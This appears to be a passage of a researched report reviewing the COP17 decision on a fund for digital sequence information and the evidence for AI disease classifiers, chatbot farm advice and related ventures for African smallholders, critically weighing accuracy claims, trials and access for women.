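The COP17 summit in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, is the best guide to the outcome for genetic data, although countries often change such drafts in the final hours. The draft keeps the indicative rates and does not make payment compulsory. It also creates a working group, if there is money for one, to develop the scheme and report to the next summit, in Ecuador in 2028.

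The draft also postpones the most contested change. Some negotiators wanted to let firms base their payments on particular products or services instead of the whole business. Wording that the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity circulated in August 2026, with its own suggested edits, would have adopted this option outright (IIFB 2026). The president's draft only invites views and asks for a study. If only 50 million dollars of the example firm's billion came from products that relied on sequence data, a rate of 0.1% would yield 50,000 dollars instead of 1 million. The fund would need twenty times as many such firms to raise the same amount, though more of them might be willing to pay.

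African governments have focused on who controls the fund. At preparatory talks in Nairobi in August, Egypt spoke for 54 African countries and called for the convention's member countries to review the fund's founding documents (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Those documents include an agreement between UN agencies and the convention's secretariat. South Africa made the same demand on behalf of a group of 20 countries that are especially rich in species.

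Drug companies object to the design. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how firms use the data to discover medicines. Companies also want national authorities to accept the fund's certificates, so that they don't pay twice. The draft partly addresses this by supporting annual certificates on a trial basis, but leaves their legal effect to be decided later. The complaint about paying twice seems more serious than the general one about design, because a company gains little by paying if it still faces a claim from the country of origin.

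European governments have supported a common fund provided that the data stays open, and Germany, Norway, Britain and the EU helped pay to set it up, according to the draft. But they have not made their own companies contribute. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had a law to encourage payments, or was even discussing one. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI said that, as a result, a company can ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. That problem will probably last until several large economies act together.

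Even a successful fund might do little for a particular smallholder. The draft allows early payouts only if the fund reaches 150 million dollars. Half would go to the needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, and half to developing countries and economies in transition. Of the countries' half, 20% would be split equally, which comes to about 107,000 dollars each if 140 countries qualify. Another 70% would follow an index of biodiversity, which would favour countries rich in wild species over those with many farmers. A family that has preserved an old variety of sorghum would depend on its community counting as a recipient. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, demanded that such communities also have a real voice in how others generate and use the data, which money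 from the fund would not give them.

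## What AI tools have done on African farms since 2021

In the road map's most specific technical claim, Gwagwa and colleagues write that a Kenyan start-up trained software to recognise diseases in crop leaves, reached 94% accuracy after ten rounds of training, and could pass 99% with fine-tuning. These figures could mislead a farmer into thinking that a phone app is almost always right. They are poor evidence for that, partly because of where they seem to have come from.

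### The 94% classifier

The road map cites a CNN story from April 2019 about Google's new AI lab in Ghana, but a likelier source is a talk from October of that year. *Plant Disease Classification with TensorFlow Lite on Android* (Obam, 2019) showed programmers at a developer event in Yaoundé, Cameroon, how to build a plant-disease app. Their task was to recognise "species and diseases in the crop leaves", which is nearly the road map's wording, and Obam's written tutorial on the subject comes directly after the CNN story in the road map's reference list. The match is only probable, because neither percentage appears in the text of the slides, but if it is right, what the road map describes as a Kenyan start-up was a programming lesson in Cameroon.

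The software is a convolutional neural network. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and slides small filters across it to detect edges and colours, then combines these into larger patterns such as spots or curled leaf margins. Developers usually start with a network that someone else has trained on everyday photos. They add a final layer with one output for each combination of crop and disease, and train that layer on labelled photos of leaves, adjusting it slightly after each batch. They then fine-tune the network by letting the older layers change too, in small steps.

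*Fine tuning models for plant disease detection*, a tutorial for Google's TensorFlow machine-learning software, shows programmers a similar process using cassava photos. It includes pictures that fit none of the known categories. Without them, a classifier has to assign every picture to a known category, so it could label a photo of a shoe as a cassava disease.

Developers test the finished model on images they held back from training, and high scores on this test can mislead. Obam used 54,306 images from PlantVillage, a public collection in which most photos show a single picked leaf on a plain background. The held-back images look the same. In 2016 Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained models on the same collection, and their best one scored 99.35% on held-back PlantVillage images but about 31% on pictures from other sources. These models evidently learn partly from the background, because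 a model that Noyan trained in 2022 on just eight background pixels from each PlantVillage image still got 49% right, when guessing would give under 3%.

Goel notes in *Using Transfer Learning to Adapt MobileNet for General Plant Disease Detection* that models trained on PlantVillage often fail on field photos, which have shade, soil and overlapping leaves, and tries to fix this by training further on a messier collection. Recent field results from Africa are scarce. The 85% accuracy reported for a Ghanaian app in 2025 is based on user feedback, not on laboratory checks of the same plants.

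Even a tool that really was 94% accurate would be less useful than that figure suggests, because many of its alarms would be false. If 100 of 1,000 plants were diseased and the tool was right about 94% of the sick plants and 94% of the healthy ones, it would flag 94 sick plants and 54 healthy ones, so 36% of its alarms would be false. At 85% accuracy, it would flag 85 sick plants and 135 healthy ones, and 61% of its alarms would be false.

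Farmers mostly photograph plants that already look ill, which makes a tool's alarms more reliable. If half of 1,000 photographed plants were diseased, a tool with 94% accuracy would give 470 correct alarms and 30 false ones, so 6% of its alarms would be false. The same software could therefore work well for a farmer checking a sick-looking plant with a phone, but waste a lot of pesticide if it were used with a drone to scan a whole field of mostly healthy plants.

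### Ten teams and three case studies

The Ghanaian app came from AI4AFS (Artificial Intelligence for Agriculture and Food Systems), the AI4D network that funded ten African teams from late 2021. Staff of the African Technology Policy Studies Network in Nairobi, which managed the grants, describe AI4AFS in *Enhancing Africa’s agriculture and food systems through responsible and gender inclusive AI*. They invited short concept notes, then full proposals, and chose teams that brought together researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The criteria included experience, technical ability, governance and a clear budget. The network wanted each project to reach at least 100 farmers and to improve yields or disease detection by at least 20%.

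In Machakos County, Kenya, a team built a warning system for two tomato pests, the leafminer and the whitefly. Software compares satellite data with past records and alerts farmers by phone when temperature changes suggest pests may be present. The project had about 200 beneficiaries, and the case study reports no change in yields or losses. More farmers adopted the tool after the team introduced it alongside water traps and pheromones, so any fall in losses would have been hard to attribute to the software.

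The Ghanaian team's app covers cassava, maize, tomato and cashew. The team planned for it to work offline, read results aloud in English and Twi, and send doubtful cases to a human expert. About 1,000 farmers installed it with help from kiosk attendants, and the team shared it with 2,000 through WhatsApp.

Farmers reported a 15% reduction in crop loss, which could mean that losses fell by 15% of their earlier level or by 15 percentage points. If pests had been taking 30 of every 100 units of the crop, the first would raise the harvest from 70 to 74.5 units, a gain of about 6%, and the second would raise it to 85, a gain of about 21%. Only the second would meet the network's target for yields.

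In Nigeria, a third team worked with growers of Nsukka yellow pepper, many of them women. The team built a disease detector that sorts plants into healthy and unhealthy, an irrigation system that farmers control by text message, and an advice app. The reported results include about 30% fewer pest infestations and 40% better use of water. The figures for the increase in cultivated land are inconsistent. The increase is 50% in one passage, but in another, farmers went from one or two hectares to four or five, at least doubling their land.

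The managers relied mainly on interviews with project leaders, along with documents and site visits. They did not compare users with similar farmers who lacked the tools, so a good season or a better price could explain some of the gains. They also did not measure what happened to hired workers, one of the main concerns in the road map. Three self-reported cases are not enough to support their conclusion that the findings "confirm" that AI can significantly improve productivity.

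### Working across disciplines, and who gets funded

Gwagwa and colleagues asked what helps or hinders engineers who want to work with lawyers and people in the media. The experience of the AI4AFS network suggests that funders can get mixed teams by paying for them. Its Nigerian project brought together the University of Nigeria, an association of women engineers and a technology company. But none of the three published cases lists a legal or media organisation as a partner. The network covered intellectual property and policy briefs in training courses, which cost less than having a lawyer on the team but are probably less useful for writing contracts.

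Farmers resisted giving the Ghanaian team information because many researchers had come before and the farmers' lives had not changed. Collaboration between engineers and lawyers would not overcome this resistance. The farmers' complaint is a good reason to measure their incomes.

Gwagwa and his co-authors also asked which budgets were available and why so much funding ran through universities. In November 2023, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI and development, with a focus on Africa. Britain pledged £38 million of it. The plans included at least eight responsible AI laboratories at African universities and help for at least ten countries with regulation. The total was several times the CA$20 million provided for the original AI4D Africa programme, but the announcement did not specify a share for farming. Funders presumably favour universities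 largely because they can train people and keep a laboratory running after a grant ends.

In the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform, which the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran, five groups built farm chatbots for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Their members were companies, nonprofits and international research centres, and none were universities. A government that wants its own universities to lead this work cannot assume that they will get funding without its help.

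### How a question becomes advice

The road map appeared almost a year before ChatGPT, and Gwagwa and his colleagues did not foresee that large language models, the systems behind such chatbots, would give farm advice. Demand for advice already existed. Kenya has roughly one public adviser for every 5,000 farmers, according to *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026).

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) explains the five Gates-funded services through the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who calls a number and asks in Swahili when to plant.

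1. A speech-recognition model turns her words into text, and a translation model puts the text into English.
2. Another module works out that the question is about beans and depends on the weather, and requests a forecast.
3. The system searches a library of farming guidance for relevant passages, such as a planting calendar.
4. A language model writes an answer from the forecast and those passages. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, gives the operator more control over the advice than the model's memory would.
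5. The system translates the answer into Swahili and reads it out, five to eight seconds after she asked.

Errors can accumulate across these steps. If four of them each handled 95% of questions correctly, and their errors were independent, only about 81% of questions would pass through all four without an error. The first step makes more errors in languages with little recorded speech or no standard spelling, and the later steps can't recover a misrecognized word.

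Interpreting a photograph usually requires a model that can process images, but the search for advice can then work in much the same way. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who speaks to an app in Kikuyu and sends a picture of her maize. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray she can't afford.

A survey suggests that her problem is common. The research firm 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 farmers about the Gates-funded services, and half of those who had not followed the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. A third of farmers did not find the information easy to understand. Satisfaction was still high. The average net promoter score, which subtracts the share of unhappy users from the share of very happy ones, was 60, against a benchmark of 26 for digital farm services in Kenya. But as Collis and colleagues acknowledge, those surveyed were not typical smallholders,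 since 30% had a degree or similar qualification.

One of the five services, FarmerChat, comes from the nonprofit Digital Green and has nearly 600,000 users. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* found that most of the 450 Kenyan users surveyed trusted FarmerChat's guidance, which is good only if the guidance is right. Digital Green helped to run the survey.

*Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which government extension officers, who advise farmers, check the AI's draft advice before it goes out. The 36 farmers surveyed strongly agreed that this check increased their trust, and most believed that the service had saved most of their crop. The developers take this as proof that purely automated advice lacks credibility, but the survey can't prove that because it did not compare these farmers with a group that received unchecked advice.

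Checking also takes time. If 5,000 farmers each send one question a month and an officer spends three minutes checking each answer, the work takes 250 hours a month, well over a full-time job even without any farm visits. A service could reserve human checks for uncertain diagnoses and expensive or dangerous chemicals, but it would then depend on the software to flag uncertain diagnoses accurately.

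### Yields and incomes

No finished trial in Africa appears to have measured how advice from a language model affects farmers' yields or incomes. The available figures are forecasts or lack a comparison group. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits one service, Virtual Agronomist, with yields 1.6 times higher and profits up to 4.7 times higher. The profit figure is the best case, and farmers who sign up for such a service may already be more ambitious or better supplied than their neighbours.

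Stewart Collis, who works on digital farming at the Gates Foundation, expects more modest gains, with productivity rising by 15% and income by up to 25%. His forecast is quoted in *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？* (钱, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai on a new Kenyan advice app. Kenyan maize yields have been stuck at around 1.5 tonnes per hectare since the 1990s, according to Keenan, Bulte and colleagues. If the forecast holds, a 15% increase would add about 225 kilograms per hectare, which would matter to a poor family.

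The largest relevant trial is under way in Nakuru County, Kenya. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a plan to collect 3,000 observations from 600 villages. A computer randomly assigned the villages to four equal groups, which receive FarmerChat, a motivational video, both, or neither. Assigning whole villages makes farmers in the comparison group less likely to pick up the advice from a neighbour. The researchers will measure yields and income as secondary outcomes, and the trial runs until March 2027.

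A second trial, in Ethiopia's Oromia region, covers 317 villages and about 2,600 farming households and runs until January 2028. Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, will compare villages without FarmerChat training, villages where advisers learn to use FarmerChat, and villages where advisers also introduce it to farmers.

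The Ethiopian trial may be too small to show whether the app raises farmers' income. Its designers calculate that they have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in annual farm revenue of about 21%. They could easily miss a 15% rise. If only half the farmers in a village used the app and the rest gained nothing, users would have to gain 42% on average to raise the whole group's average by 21%. A finding of "no significant effect" would therefore not rule out a gain that farmers would value.

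Two smaller studies have a narrower scope. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* describes a trial in 240 Nigerian villages, where researchers plan to measure maize yields and profit margins. Every farmer can use the AI tool, so the researchers can compare ways of explaining risk but cannot compare farmers with and without AI. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot, due to end in January 2027, that has a comparison group without the service. The service combines advice with help in coordinating farmers and rural entrepreneurs, and only the later full trial will test advice alone.

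Trials of text messages to farmers are a reason to wait for more than one result before judging an AI tool. Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan (2019), in *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production*, found that text messages raised yields among Kenyan sugar cane farmers by 11.5% compared with farmers who got none. When they repeated the trial, the messages had no significant effect. A chatbot, unlike a text message, can answer questions, but the farmers using it face the same shortages of cash and fertiliser.

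### Women's access

Women made up 38% of the farmers in the 60 Decibels survey of the Gates-funded services, and they gave higher satisfaction scores than men. In the Kenyan tomato project, 36% of the sampled farmers were women. Both shares are lower than women's share of African farm workers, which the road map puts at nearly half. The women's satisfaction scores come only from those who already had a phone and had learned to use the service.

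Many farmers can't use AI tools that need a smartphone or mobile internet. The mobile industry body GSMA estimated in 2025 that women in sub-Saharan Africa were 29% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Collis told Yicai that in some of the places where the Gates Foundation works, about 60% of farming people still have basic phones. A service that answers ordinary voice calls can reach them, though callers can't send it a photograph of a leaf. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that in early tests of FarmerChat, women benefited from a simpler sign-up and from other users' help in getting started.

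Involving women and disabled people in design can also help. In *An integrated approach to gender equality, diversity, and inclusion*, Ozor, Nwakaire and colleagues (2025) studied small groups of women and disabled people who took part in developing farm AI in Nigeria and Uganda. The participants became more confident and more willing to use the tools. That is useful, but the road map's question was whether AI would improve the terms on which women farm, and answering it requires evidence on income, credit and control of land. The Ethiopian trial will at least examine whether FarmerChat reaches women whom advisers usually miss.

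### Twiga Foods and Hello Tractor

The road map gives the Kenyan food distributor Twiga Foods as its example of AI helping women to borrow. The borrowers in IBM's 2018 pilot with Twiga were 220 small food retailers, not farmers. The average loan was about 30 dollars, and IBM reported that orders grew by 30% and retailers' profits by 6%. These results do not show whether a woman with no title to her land could get a loan for seed.

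Twiga raised 50 million dollars in 2021, but in August 2023 it cut 283 jobs, about a third of its staff. In 2025 it bought majority stakes in three distributors of packaged consumer goods, a business much less connected to small farms than the fruit and vegetable trade it started with.

Hello Tractor has done better. It is an independent company that worked with IBM on a pilot, though it is called "IBM's Hello Tractor" in the road map. Owners fit tracking devices to their tractors, and local agents collect bookings from farmers, including those without smartphones. The company has also begun financing tractors for people who repay the cost from what they earn by hiring them out. It says it has served more than a million farmers, but that figure doesn't measure how much more they harvested or how many days of paid work their neighbours lost.
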